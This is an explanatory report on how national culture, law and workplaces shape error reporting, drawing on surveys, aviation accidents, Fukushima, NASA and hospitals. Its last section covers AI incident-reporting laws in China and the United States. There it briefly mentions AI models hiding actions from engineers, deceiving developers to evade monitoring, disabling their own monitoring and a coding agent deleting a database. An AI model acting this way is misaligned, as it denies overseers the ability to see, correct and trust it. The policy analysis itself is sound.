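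For *Error management practices interacting with national and organizational culture*, Göktürk, Bozoglu and Günçavdi (2017) ran five focus groups in two departments of Turkish state universities. They found slow detection of errors, little reporting and worries about losing face, which they connected with collectivism and high power distance. But the Turkish employees in the 33-country survey, all from Izmir, scored close to the overall average on all four motives. Focus groups in one country can show how concern for face discourages reporting, but not whether it does so more there than elsewhere.

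### How much two countries overlap

Imagine that employees in two countries, Northland and Southland, rate their willingness to admit a mistake on a scale from 1 to 7. The average is 4.4 in Northland and 4.0 in Southland, and the standard deviation within each country is 1, so the gap is 0.4 standard deviations. Now pick one employee at random from each country. The Northlander's lead will be 0.4 on average, but it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because both people vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the Northlander scores higher is

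**Φ(0.4 ÷ 1.41) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 61%**

Here Φ(0.28) is the share of a bell curve below a point 0.28 standard deviations above its centre. Someone who always bet on the Southlander would still win 39% of the time.

The same calculation shows roughly how large the differences are in the real studies. The gaps in silence below are calculated from the averages and spreads that Knoll and colleagues published.

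| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that a random person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking Canada above China, silence out of fear | 0.95 | 75% |
| United States above Hungary, error management culture | 0.69 | 69% |
| United States above Germany, error management culture | 0.63 | 67% |
| Germany above China, silence out of fear | 0.42 | 62% |
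| United States above Germany, learning from errors | 0.38 | 61% |
| Germany above Hungary, error management culture | 0.15 | 54% |
| Japan above Germany, silence out of fear | 0.12 | 53% |

Canada and China had the highest and lowest averages for silence out of fear, so guessing from nationality which of two employees scores higher is right about 75% of the time at best in that study. Most pairs of countries are much closer. Country accounted for 5% to 8% of the variation in the four silence motives. If the country averages also follow a bell curve, the typical gap between two countries picked at random is a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, and the guess is right 57% to 59% of the time.

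Work values also vary more within countries than between them. *The influence of construal of self on internal auditors' judgments on whistle‐blowing* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 32 countries, in which more than 80% of the variation was within countries.

Small gaps between countries matter more when comparing groups than when comparing individuals. Ten randomly chosen employees from Northland would have a higher average than ten from Southland about 81% of the time. With a hundred from each, Northland's average would almost always be higher.

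But real companies do not hire at random. Suppose an AI developer in each country hires only people who score above 6 on willingness to admit mistakes. About 5.5% of Northlanders and 2.3% of Southlanders qualify, so the Southland company has to search harder. But its hires average 6.37, compared with 6.42 at the Northland company, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05. If the companies select only for mathematical talent, and that talent is unrelated to willingness to admit mistakes, the full gap of 0.4 remains. It is an open question which case real AI developers resemble more, and nobody can answer it from national averages.

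Companies within a country also differ from each other about as much as countries do. Among the German firms that van Dyck and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of error management culture was 0.41 points on the five-point scale. The gap later found between American and German employees on the same scale was 0.36 points. Part of the spread between firms is noise, because each firm's score came from only three or four managers on average. Even so, an engineer who wants a workplace that treats errors well would do better to ask about the company than the country.

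### Can researchers compare the answers at all?

All these comparisons assume that the same answer means the same thing in Chinese, German and English. Translation is the obvious problem, and researchers usually deal with it by having one person translate the questions and another translate them back. Knoll and colleagues did this for every language. But even a perfect translation can produce misleading averages, because people may use the scale differently. A simple model of an answer is

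**answer = starting point + slope × real tendency**

The slope is how much an answer changes with the person's real tendency. The starting point reflects everything else that raises or lowers answers, such as a word that sounds harsher in one language. Suppose employees in two countries have the same real tendency to stay silent, 3.0, and the slope is 1 in both. If the starting point is 0 in one country and 0.5 in the other, the average answers will be 3.0 and 3.5. With a standard deviation of 1.25, that is a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, even though the real tendency is the same in both groups.

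Statisticians can test for this when a questionnaire has several items for each trait. If the starting points are the same, people in different countries with the same overall tendency should give the same answers to each item. Knoll and colleagues found that the items grouped into the same four motives across their samples and that the slopes were similar enough, but the starting points differed. They then estimated country averages with a method that allows some items to differ between countries, and found only a few that did.

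The ranking of countries is therefore usable but imprecise. In a few places the questionnaire hardly worked. In Pakistan, the three questions about fear were meant to be similar, but people's answers to them were only weakly related. Their reliability was 0.39, and researchers normally want at least about 0.70.

Some people also agree with almost any statement, and others prefer the ends of a scale to the middle. Klar, Christopher Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Personality, culture and extreme response style*, found that national culture helped to predict the preference for the ends, although adding personality improved their model more. These habits can look like differences in how people treat errors.

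Horvath acknowledges that Americans' higher scores might come from a tendency to agree with survey statements. If this tendency made Americans score 0.2 points higher than Germans on everything, removing its effect would reduce the gap in error management culture from 0.36 points to 0.16, and the gap in learning from 0.23 to 0.03. The tendency would also make error management culture appear to explain learning, since people who tend to agree would score high on both.

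English-speaking Canadians scored high on questions where agreement means silence, while Americans scored high on questions where agreement means openness. A shared habit of choosing high answers could produce both results, or Canadians may really be quiet about errors and Americans open about them. A questionnaire that mixed statements about hiding errors with statements about discussing them would help to distinguish these explanations, because people who agreed with everything would contradict themselves.

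The choice of respondents can matter as much as the language. On the same 17 statements about error management culture, German managers in 1998 gave their firms an average of 3.43, while the German employees whom Horvath recruited online gave theirs 3.91. That difference is larger than the gap between Horvath's German and American respondents.

### Tolerance of errors as a national measure

Frese and colleagues measured error tolerance for 58 countries. They treated it as a practice, meaning how people in a country behave rather than how they would like to behave. Error tolerance differs from error management culture, which requires people to act on errors. A workplace where people accept mistakes and do nothing about them is tolerant but has a poor error management culture.

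This difference may help explain why tolerance is linked to both accidents and corruption. People who readily forgive a colleague's honest mistake may also forgive her for skipping a safety check or taking a bribe. A single national score for tolerance cannot show whether people distinguish honest mistakes from misconduct, as a just culture requires.

The measurement is also less reliable than the long list of countries suggests. The ranks for intolerance of errors, which put West Germany second and the Netherlands twelfth, came from a single item in the GLOBE questionnaire, so a slightly different wording might have changed them. That item belongs to the humane orientation scale, which Horvath notes has rather poor statistical properties as a whole.

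### Whistleblowing in China, Germany, Russia and the United States

Most research on whistleblowing comes from English-speaking countries. *The influence of construal of self on internal auditors' judgments on whistle‐blowing* counts 80 studies in leading accounting journals, 67 of them from Anglo-American countries, three from China and two from Korea. Evidence is especially thin on South Korea, which has its own AI developers.

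*A Comparative Study of the Whistleblowing Activities* (Clark, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared China, Taiwan, Russia and the United States. Personal relationships and networks, known in Chinese as *guanxi*, had a greater effect on willingness to blow the whistle among Chinese and Taiwanese respondents than among Americans and Russians. This fits the idea that group loyalty affects whom people are willing to expose. A single average for China could therefore mislead, because the same engineer might answer differently about a stranger than about an old classmate.

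*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) is the most useful study for judging the others. It surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia, and compared what people said they would do about fraud or corruption with what they reported having done when they faced a real decision. The same factors mattered for both intentions and reported actions, and the results were similar in all three countries. Company rank made no clear difference, although one might expect junior employees to be more hesitant, especially where power distance is high.

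Similar results here mean that the same things encourage or discourage whistleblowing among Chinese, German and Russian employees. Even when employees in two countries respond to the threat of retaliation in the same way, their reporting rates can be very different because retaliation is more common in one country.

Oelrich also cites earlier research in which far more people said they would blow the whistle than actually did. If people exaggerate more in some countries than in others, a survey of intentions can rank countries in the wrong order. For example, if 80% of employees in one country say they would report a fraud and 40% do, while in another country 60% say they would and 45% do, the survey would rank the first country higher even though its employees report fraud less often.

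Fraud and corruption are violations, not errors, so these surveys provide little evidence about whether employees admit their own mistakes. An employee may be willing to report an embezzler but keep quiet about a permission setting she changed by accident. At an AI developer, the surveys are more relevant to an engineer who discovers that the company has knowingly skipped a safety test.

In Oelrich's comparison, fear of retaliation also had a larger effect on real decisions than on imagined ones, as did compliance measures such as training, a code of conduct and a designated compliance officer. People who only imagine the situation underestimate how much their employer's behaviour will influence them. Surveys of intentions therefore probably understate the importance of the workplace, and a researcher who relied on them could easily attribute too much to national culture.

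## The record in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Accidents at airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals can show what people do when a mistake might kill them, which surveys about imagined mistakes cannot. Over decades of such accidents, investigators have often established who knew about a danger and whom they told. Their inquiries are detailed but cover only cases that went badly wrong, and accident rates measure harm rather than disclosure. None of these records comes from AI developers, so they are evidence only about how culture, law and company practice affect disclosure in other industries.

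### Pilots and their captains

The psychologists Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt surveyed more than 15,000 pilots in over 20 countries. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, describes the results. Crew resource management trains pilots to share information and challenge each other's mistakes. It began in the United States, and it was less effective when airlines used it unchanged with crews in other countries.

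Pilots from 22 countries gave their views on whether juniors should question a captain's decisions. Moroccan, Filipino and Taiwanese pilots were the most accepting of an autocratic captain, and Irish, Danish and Norwegian pilots the least. South Korean pilots were the sixth most accepting and American pilots the sixth least. The ranking roughly matches national scores for power distance, with exceptions such as Malaysia, which has one of the highest national scores in the world but had less deferential pilots than South Korea.

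Pilots from different countries also had much in common. They loved their work, and many believed that fatigue and emergencies did not impair their judgement. People who think they are immune to error see little need for a colleague to check them, so attitudes shared across a profession can discourage disclosure in every country.

Airlines differed greatly too. At one, 68% of pilots believed the company would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19% at another. Helmreich and colleagues did not name the airlines, so some of this gap could reflect national differences. They concluded that there are no good or bad national cultures for safety, but that some organisations discourage efforts to improve it.

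Observers also sat in cockpits at three airlines and recorded what crews did on ordinary flights. They promised that neither managers nor regulators would learn who had done what.

| | Errors per flight | Share with consequences | Errors with consequences per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 0.86 | 18% | 15 |
| Airline B | 1.9 | 25% | 48 |
| Airline C | 2.5 | 7% | 18 |

Airline C's crews made almost three times as many errors as airline A's, but about the same number with consequences. C's crews also faced far fewer outside dangers, such as bad weather, which may be why a smaller share of their errors had consequences. If all three airlines reported every error, C would look the worst, although B had the most errors with consequences.

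More than half of these "errors" were deliberate shortcuts, which count as violations under the definition used here. In one airline's fleet, crews often left checklists unfinished or did not use them. This came to light through a promise of anonymity. The airline's own checks and government inspections had missed it, presumably because pilots behave well when an examiner is watching.

### Did deference crash Korean Air's planes?

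The journalist Malcolm Gladwell gave the best-known cultural explanation of accidents in *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of his book *Outliers* (2008). He argued that Korean Air crashed so often in the 1990s because junior pilots were too deferential to contradict their captains clearly. MPR News' *Why do airplanes crash?* (2008) quotes him telling CNN that the airline's problem was a "cultural legacy" of hierarchy, rather than old planes or badly trained pilots.

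His main example is Korean Air flight 801, which hit a hill near the airport on the Pacific island of Guam on 6 August 1997. Readers can check his argument step by step against the account of the crash in *Boeing 747-300*, by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

The radio signal that normally guides a plane down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in stages, using their distance from a beacon. The captain was tired and said during the descent that he was "really sleepy". He lost track of the plane's position and ordered each lower altitude too early. When the flight engineer asked whether the signal was working, the captain said it was, and the first officer then said it was "not usable".

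About half a minute before the recording ended, an automatic voice announced that the plane was 500 feet above the ground. The first officer sounded astonished. A warning about the rate of descent followed, and he said the rate was fine. Shortly afterwards he called for the captain to abandon the landing, and he and the flight engineer said they could not see the runway. The captain agreed after a few seconds and added power, but too late to prevent the crash, which killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

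The American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blamed the captain's flying and the other two men's failure to monitor or challenge him. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) lists all 36 of the NTSB's findings, which partly support Gladwell. The NTSB found that the first officer should have challenged the captain earlier, and that the captain should have reacted properly when he did.

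But on a recording, a first officer who sees the danger and is too polite to mention it sounds much like one who has not seen it. This first officer's astonishment, and his remark that the rate of descent was fine, suggest that he did not know how low the plane was until very late. If so, more courage would not have helped much. He needed to monitor the instruments better, which depends on training as much as on deference.

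The findings also include several causes unrelated to Korean manners. In the simulator, Korean Air's pilots had practised only one approach of this general kind, and it was simpler than Guam's. The Korean regulator supervised the airline poorly. The American controller did not tell the crew their position or monitor the rest of the descent. The FAA had disabled most of Guam's low-altitude warning system because of frequent false alarms. Had it been fully working, the system would have given the controller about 64 seconds' notice, which the NTSB thought was enough to prevent the crash.

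The blog Ask a Korean (2013) published a rebuttal of Gladwell. Three of the seven Korean Air crashes Gladwell listed between 1978 and 1997 were attacks. Soviet fighters shot at two of the planes, and North Korean agents bombed the third. Gladwell also treated the captain as the unquestioned senior man, although the flight engineer was 58 and the captain 44, and age also confers status in Korea. The first officer and flight engineer had both graduated from the Air Force Academy, which the captain had not attended. The investigators wrote that the crew might have cleared the hill if the first officer had seized the controls six seconds before impact, but Gladwell wrote that they would have.

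The blog also counted about 90% of the cockpit conversation as English. This weakens Gladwell's claim that the airline recovered partly because a rule requiring pilots to speak English freed them from the ranks built into Korean grammar. It doesn't refute the claim, because standard English phrases for reading a checklist don't help much with telling a superior that he is wrong.

Greenspun (2009), in *Foreign Airline Safety versus U.S. Major Airlines*, offers a different explanation, which is that first officers at foreign airlines have less flying experience than those at major American ones. Inexperience and deference are hard to separate, because a novice has good reason to assume the captain knows best.

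Deference can still contribute to a crash. In 2013 a plane from Seoul, flown by Korean Air's rival Asiana, crashed at San Francisco. The trainee captain at the controls and his instructor each thought the other had the authority to abandon the landing. In a report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB judged that the trainee's deference to authority "likely played some role" in his failure to act, which is a much weaker claim than Gladwell's and easier to defend.

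### Power distance and accidents in 68 countries

A few crashes cannot show whether deferential countries have more accidents in general. Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, counted accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012, leaving out hijackings and attacks. Earlier studies had found that accidents correlate with power distance, but poor countries tend to have both high power distance and bad runways. Enomoto and Geisler therefore controlled for the number of flights, income per person and winter weather. With power distance as the measure of culture, their equation was

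**accidents = −2.1 + 0.000005 × flights − 0.0006 × income + 2.98 × weather + 0.498 × power distance**

Countries that scored 10 points higher on power distance had about five more accidents over the 43 years, and the link was statistically significant. More individualist countries had fewer accidents, with a coefficient of −0.538. Neither uncertainty avoidance nor weather made a clear difference.

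Enomoto and Geisler also expressed the results in standard deviations to compare the influences. An increase of one standard deviation in flights was associated with an increase of 0.98 standard deviations in accidents. The figure for power distance was 0.06, about the same size as the effect of income. This is consistent with culture having a modest influence, but not with Gladwell's view that culture matters more than anything else.

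A more serious problem is that the equation predicts the number of accidents rather than the rate, and adds the same number for each point of power distance however much a country flies. South Korea scores 20 points higher than the United States, so the equation attributes 10 of South Korea's 15 accidents to its greater deference. If Americans became equally deferential, the equation would also add 10 accidents to the American total of 1,335, an increase of less than 1%. It is hard to believe that the same trait could cause two-thirds of one country's accidents and almost none of another's.

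The accident rates that Enomoto and Geisler published look quite different from what Gladwell's theory would suggest.

| | Power distance | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 | 0.8 |
| China | 80 | 2.3 |
| Nigeria | 77 | 75.6 |
| France | 68 | 6.3 |
| South Korea | 60 | 2.6 |
| Japan | 54 | 2.4 |
| United States | 40 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 39 | 13.8 |
| Germany | 35 | 4.0 |

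These rates are crude. The accident counts include corporate jets and military transports, but the flight counts include only registered airlines' flights, so countries with many corporate jets look worse than they should. Still, among the countries in the table with major AI developers, there is no sign that the more deferential ones have higher accident rates.

Hofstede had only one set of scores for the whole Arab region, so eleven Arab countries all have a power distance of 80. Their accident rates run from 2.8 per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan, and identical national culture scores can't explain that 48-fold difference.

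Income is also a poor substitute for direct measures of runways, maintenance and training. In the few countries with data, income had a correlation of 0.14 with spending on airport investment and 0.05 with spending on airport maintenance. Some of the apparent effect of power distance may therefore come from bad airports and weak regulators.

A better comparison is between organisations that do similar work to similar standards. Enomoto and Geisler cite a study by Soeters and Boer (2000) of 14 NATO air forces. Air forces from countries with higher power distance lost more aircraft per 10,000 flying hours, and the result was similar after allowing for mechanical failures. With only 14 countries, one or two unusual air forces could change the result, but this is probably the best statistical evidence for the cultural explanation in aviation.

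### What changed after reform

After Korean Air had another crash in 1999, this time in Shanghai, President Kim Dae-jung called the airline's problems a matter for the whole country and moved presidential flights to Asiana. The government pushed for new management. The airline hired David Greenberg, a former Delta Air Lines executive, to run flight safety. He told the journalist Nicholas Ionides that the airline had analysed its problems at length but that "very little implementation had taken place" before he arrived.

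According to ABC News' *Korean Air upgrades service, image*, Korean Air adopted American rules on pilots' working hours and rest, and hired Boeing and Airbus to train its crews in simulators. It also trained young pilots to speak up. Its last fatal crash involved a cargo plane near London in December 1999. The New York Times' *Long Before Jeju Air Crash, South Korea Rose to Be a Model* (2025) describes how South Korea went from having one of the worst safety records to one of the best, although another Korean airline, Jeju Air, had a catastrophic crash in December 2024.

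Korean Air's improvement is unlikely to be luck. Leaving out the attacks, Gladwell's list has four crashes in about 20 years. At that rate, the airline would be expected to have five more between 2000 and 2024. It had one, a 2022 runway overrun in the Philippines that killed nobody. If crashes happen independently, the chance of one or none when five are expected is about 4%. Flying also became safer worldwide in those years, so the reforms do not explain all of the improvement.

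Most of the pilots were still Korean after the reforms, and a nation's values are unlikely to change completely in a few years. Either deference was never the main cause, or an airline can train its pilots to overcome it at work. In both cases, it is harder to predict a company's safety from its nationality. The airline changed its training, rest rules and managers at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the record which explanation is correct.

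Korean Air's record also measures crashes rather than disclosure, but Denmark provides direct evidence about reporting. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation working group, Danish air traffic controllers had rarely reported their mistakes because they could face punishment and bad publicity. In 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory and confidential, and banned penalties for people who reported, except in cases such as gross negligence. The guide says that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from 15 the year before.

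The number of mistakes can't have increased 65-fold in a year, so controllers must have reported a much larger share of them. In terms of the earlier inequality, the law made it safer to admit a mistake and riskier to hide one. Danish culture stayed the same. Denmark's power distance score is 18, one of the lowest in the world, yet its controllers had reported almost none of their mistakes before the law changed. A relaxed attitude to bosses evidently doesn't make people report mistakes when the law punishes them for doing so.

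American airlines have used a similar bargain. A programme the FAA set up in the 1990s protects crews from regulatory action over many kinds of incident if they report them. A team from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report and tells the crew what it will do about the problem. According to Helmreich and colleagues, American Airlines received more than 3,500 reports a year. The feedback probably matters as well as the protection, since many employees in the 33-country survey of silence kept quiet because they thought nothing would change.

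### Air traffic controllers in Europe

Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015), in *Safety sans Frontières*, surveyed 5,176 operational staff and 1,230 managers at air traffic services in 17 European countries. Three of the survey's statements were about reporting incidents: whether people who report are treated fairly, whether the organisation encourages them to voice concerns, and whether they get timely feedback. The average scores out of 5 were as follows.

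| | Operational staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 |

The gap between northern and southern operational staff is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random northerner would give a higher score than a random southerner about 94% of the time. For Canada and China, which had the largest gap in the survey of silence, the figure was 75%.

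In Southern Europe, managers and their staff also disagreed strongly about whether reporting was safe. Managers thought it was fairly safe, but the staff who would have to do it did not. In Northern Europe the two groups almost agreed. A regulator that asked only managers would therefore conclude that Southern Europe was slightly better than Western Europe, when it was much worse.

Scores for reporting were lower in countries with higher power distance (a correlation of −0.28) and higher uncertainty avoidance (−0.40). The second result agrees with the prediction that people who dislike ambiguity find errors harder to admit. But uncertainty avoidance accounts for only 16% of the variation in reporting scores. Although thousands of people answered, everyone in a country is given the same culture scores, so the comparison is between only 17 countries.

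The survey's main limitation is that it cannot separate the effects of culture, law and employer, because controllers in a country usually all work for the same national service. A bitter pay dispute or a single prosecution of a controller could also lower one country's score for years. Reader and colleagues acknowledge that the associations are not causal and warn that a low score does not necessarily mean a country's air traffic control is unsafe.

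As in the survey of silence, the tests suggested that operational staff in different regions started from different points on the scale. Managers' answers were more comparable, and the gap between north and south among them was 0.62 points, about a third of the gap among their staff. A northern manager would give a higher score than a southern one about 72% of the time. The regional difference is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

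Tear, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent perceptions of safety culture between occupational groups*, looked more closely at hierarchy in air traffic services. In countries with higher power distance, managers, controllers and administrative staff had a worse opinion of their organisation's safety culture, and the gap in opinion between managers and operational staff was wider. Power distance made no difference to the opinions of engineers and technical staff.

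That exception is relevant because AI developers employ many engineers. Perhaps technical evidence makes it easier to disagree with a boss, or perhaps engineers deal with managers less often. The engineers in this study maintain radar and communications equipment, a very different job from training AI models, so hierarchy may still affect AI engineers. Even so, the exception is a reason to doubt that national scores apply equally to every occupation.

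### "Made in Japan"

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In his introduction to the English version of its 2012 report, he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He attributed it to habits in Japanese culture such as reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority and loyalty to the group. He added that other Japanese people in the place of those responsible might well have done the same.

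Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studied Japan, replied in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture was a cop-out, because if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility. He argued that the people in charge had made choices, and that an inquiry should identify those people and the institutions that allowed their choices.

The body of the commission's report supports Curtis more than Kurokawa's introduction does. It called the accident man-made and described collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The agency that regulated nuclear power was part of the ministry that promoted it. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but the company did not build defences against one. It gave the regulator this estimate only days before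 the disaster.

Other Japanese people did behave differently. The Onagawa nuclear plant, owned by another company, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but shut down safely, largely because its builders had insisted on higher ground. At Fukushima, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, secretly disobeyed an order from headquarters to stop pumping seawater into a reactor. National culture can't explain why one Japanese company prepared for a large tsunami and another didn't.

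Curtis's argument also has a weakness, because a culture of obedience could make bad choices more likely without making them inevitable or excusing the people who make them. Testing Kurokawa's view would mean checking whether similar failures are rarer in countries where people question authority more readily.

The history of NASA, the American space agency, suggests that they are not especially rare. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster had advised against launching. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers. The presidential commission that investigated found that NASA's top officials had not known about the engineers' advice.

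In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use Challenger as an example of a risk that people knew about beforehand but did not act on. They cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who described a "normalization of deviance" at NASA. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights without disaster, so people came to regard the damage as acceptable. Even when no one hides a problem, people may take a warning less seriously as it moves up a hierarchy because they have heard similar ones before.

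NASA had another such failure 17 years later. A piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers refused, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The investigation board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

All this happened in a country with low power distance and very high individualism, so those traits do not guarantee that managers will heed warnings. But three disasters cannot show whether managers heed warnings less often in Japan than in the United States. Answering that would require knowing how many warnings engineers in each country gave and how many their managers heeded, including the many cases in which nothing went wrong.

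After the Challenger and Columbia disasters, investigators blamed NASA, its contractors and its schedule, and nobody blamed American culture. People seem more willing to blame culture when it is foreign, or when they are explaining their own to foreigners, than when the institution is familiar. The Soviet response to Chernobyl shows why politics also needs to be considered separately from culture. After the reactor exploded in 1986, the authorities tried so hard to hide the effects that, according to *Cultural Influences on Errors*, an accurate death count is impossible.

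### Hospitals in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States

Many hospitals use the same questionnaire to measure their safety culture. One part, called non-punitive response to error, asks staff whether they feel the hospital holds their mistakes against them. A 2013 study by Cordula Wagner and colleagues compared answers from 45 hospitals in the Netherlands, 622 in the United States and 74 in Taiwan. Only about 44% of the American answers to this part were favourable, so fear of blame was common even in a country that scores high on individualism.

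The three countries differed on non-punitive response, openness of communication and several other topics. Americans were the most positive overall. But hospitals in the same country differed from one another even more than the countries did.

In an earlier study, Chen and Li (2010) compared a survey of staff at 42 hospitals in Taiwan with published American results. The two countries differed clearly on three of the 12 topics: feedback about errors, openness of communication and how often staff report events. They did not differ clearly on non-punitive response to errors, so Taiwanese staff did not seem to feel much more threatened by blame than Americans did, although Taiwan's pilots were among the most deferential in Helmreich's surveys. Both hospital studies relied on staff opinions, so they cannot show how many errors were reported.

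The cause of national differences is unclear within Europe, too. *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* found that survey answers sometimes disagreed with what researchers saw in the hospitals or heard in interviews. It suggested that differences between countries might come from national culture or from how each country organises its health system.

Profession may matter more than either. *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* compared 1,033 hospital staff in the United States, Israel, Germany, Switzerland and Italy with more than 30,000 airline crew members. Pilots were the least likely to deny that fatigue affects their performance. The idea that juniors should not question seniors was rejected by 97% of pilots but only 55% of senior surgeons. Pilots had not always held these attitudes, and two decades of training in crew resource management probably contributed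 to the difference.

### What AI development lacks

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is less new than many of its developers think, and that technology companies already have many of the conditions that preceded older disasters, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a dislike of bad news. If so, companies and rules should be able to change reporting habits in AI too. But the older industries had several advantages that AI developers lack.

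Airlines make the same kinds of flight millions of times, in a few aircraft types. When several planes crash during similar approaches, investigators can see a pattern and change the training for everyone. AI models also repeat tasks millions of times, so they may produce many minor failures to study. But developers replace their models every few months and use them for very different purposes, which makes it harder to know whether two failures have the same cause or whether last year's lesson still applies.

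Pilots and controllers need a licence to work, so aviation regulators can encourage them to report mistakes by promising not to take it away if they do. AI engineers need no such licence. They fear losing their job, their shares or their reputation, and a regulator cannot protect them from those losses just by promising not to punish them. It would need a law that restrains employers.

Licensing also lets regulators check foreign companies. A foreign airline that wants to fly to the United States has to meet conditions on its aircraft and crews, and the FAA assigns an inspector to it. But after the Guam crash, the NTSB found that American checks on foreign regulators were still inadequate.

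The biggest difference may be that AI companies have no shared investigator. In the Guam case, the NTSB, an independent body, criticised the crew, the airline, the Korean regulator, the American controller, the FAA and Guam's emergency services. Probably none of them would have volunteered such a complete account of its own part. The NTSB could also use the plane's recorders, so its conclusions did not depend on anyone admitting fault. AI developers often have equally detailed records of what their models did, but no body as independent as the NTSB routinely examines those records after an incident and publishes its findings.

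Finally, pilots have an unusually strong reason to speak up, because they will probably die if the plane crashes. An AI engineer who stays silent about a fault usually faces no physical danger and may never meet the people it harms. That could make silence more common at AI companies than in cockpits. But an engineer who finds a fault before release may have weeks to make himself or herself heard, while the first officer over Guam had only seconds after he realised the danger.

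## What the law requires AI developers to report, and to whom

A change in the law can greatly change reporting, as it did among Denmark's air traffic controllers, so any comparison of AI developers in different countries has to start with what each government requires them to report. As of December 2026, the main rules in China, the United States and the European Union cover largely different events. Under these rules, almost all reports go to the state, so the public may never see them.

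### China: unlawful content and damaged networks

China's first reporting duties for generative AI concern what the models produce. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, summarises two of them. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI services, a provider must promptly remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain the model if necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users. The deep-synthesis provisions, which cover AI-made images, sound and video, require providers to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and make a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

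The CAC also decides which models may launch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), explains that providers whose services could sway public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment. To pass, they must show that the model upholds core socialist values and avoids discrimination, among other things. A company that later reports unlawful output is therefore telling the regulator that an approved model has failed the standard, which may also be unwelcome to the officials who approved it.

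Separate measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four hours. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none, while a company that hid an incident with serious consequences faces a heavier penalty. These measures apply to any company that runs a network, so an AI developer has to report a large data leak.

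Chinese officials also worry about worse things than leaks and banned content. Zhang and colleagues note that a national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide to generative AI emergencies. The guide sorts incidents, including cyberattacks by AI and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. The AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, covered loss of human control and weapons of mass destruction in its 2025 version.

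But the guide and the framework are only guidance, and the binding duties mostly concern content and network security. Suppose engineers in Hangzhou find that a model has been hiding its actions from them during an internal test. If the model produced no banned content and damaged no network, none of the binding rules clearly requires the company to tell anyone.

### Three American state laws

In California, a developer might have to report the same discovery. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers, those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It is the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026.

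New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's law starts on the same day, but its audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

In California, any of four events counts as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
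- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

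Most of the AI incidents that made the news in 2026 were probably not reportable under this definition. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The same seems true of the incidents in which Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during security tests. If so, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to disclose those incidents, which makes the disclosure better evidence that the company was willing to report them.

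The deception rule is also the only one of the four that can apply when nobody has been harmed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Gomez and colleagues that found no duty to report near misses in SB 53 or EU law. That is slightly too strong for California, where a developer could have to report a model that disabled its own monitoring, even if engineers caught it in time. But an agent that nearly shut down a hospital without deceiving its developer would not have to be reported.

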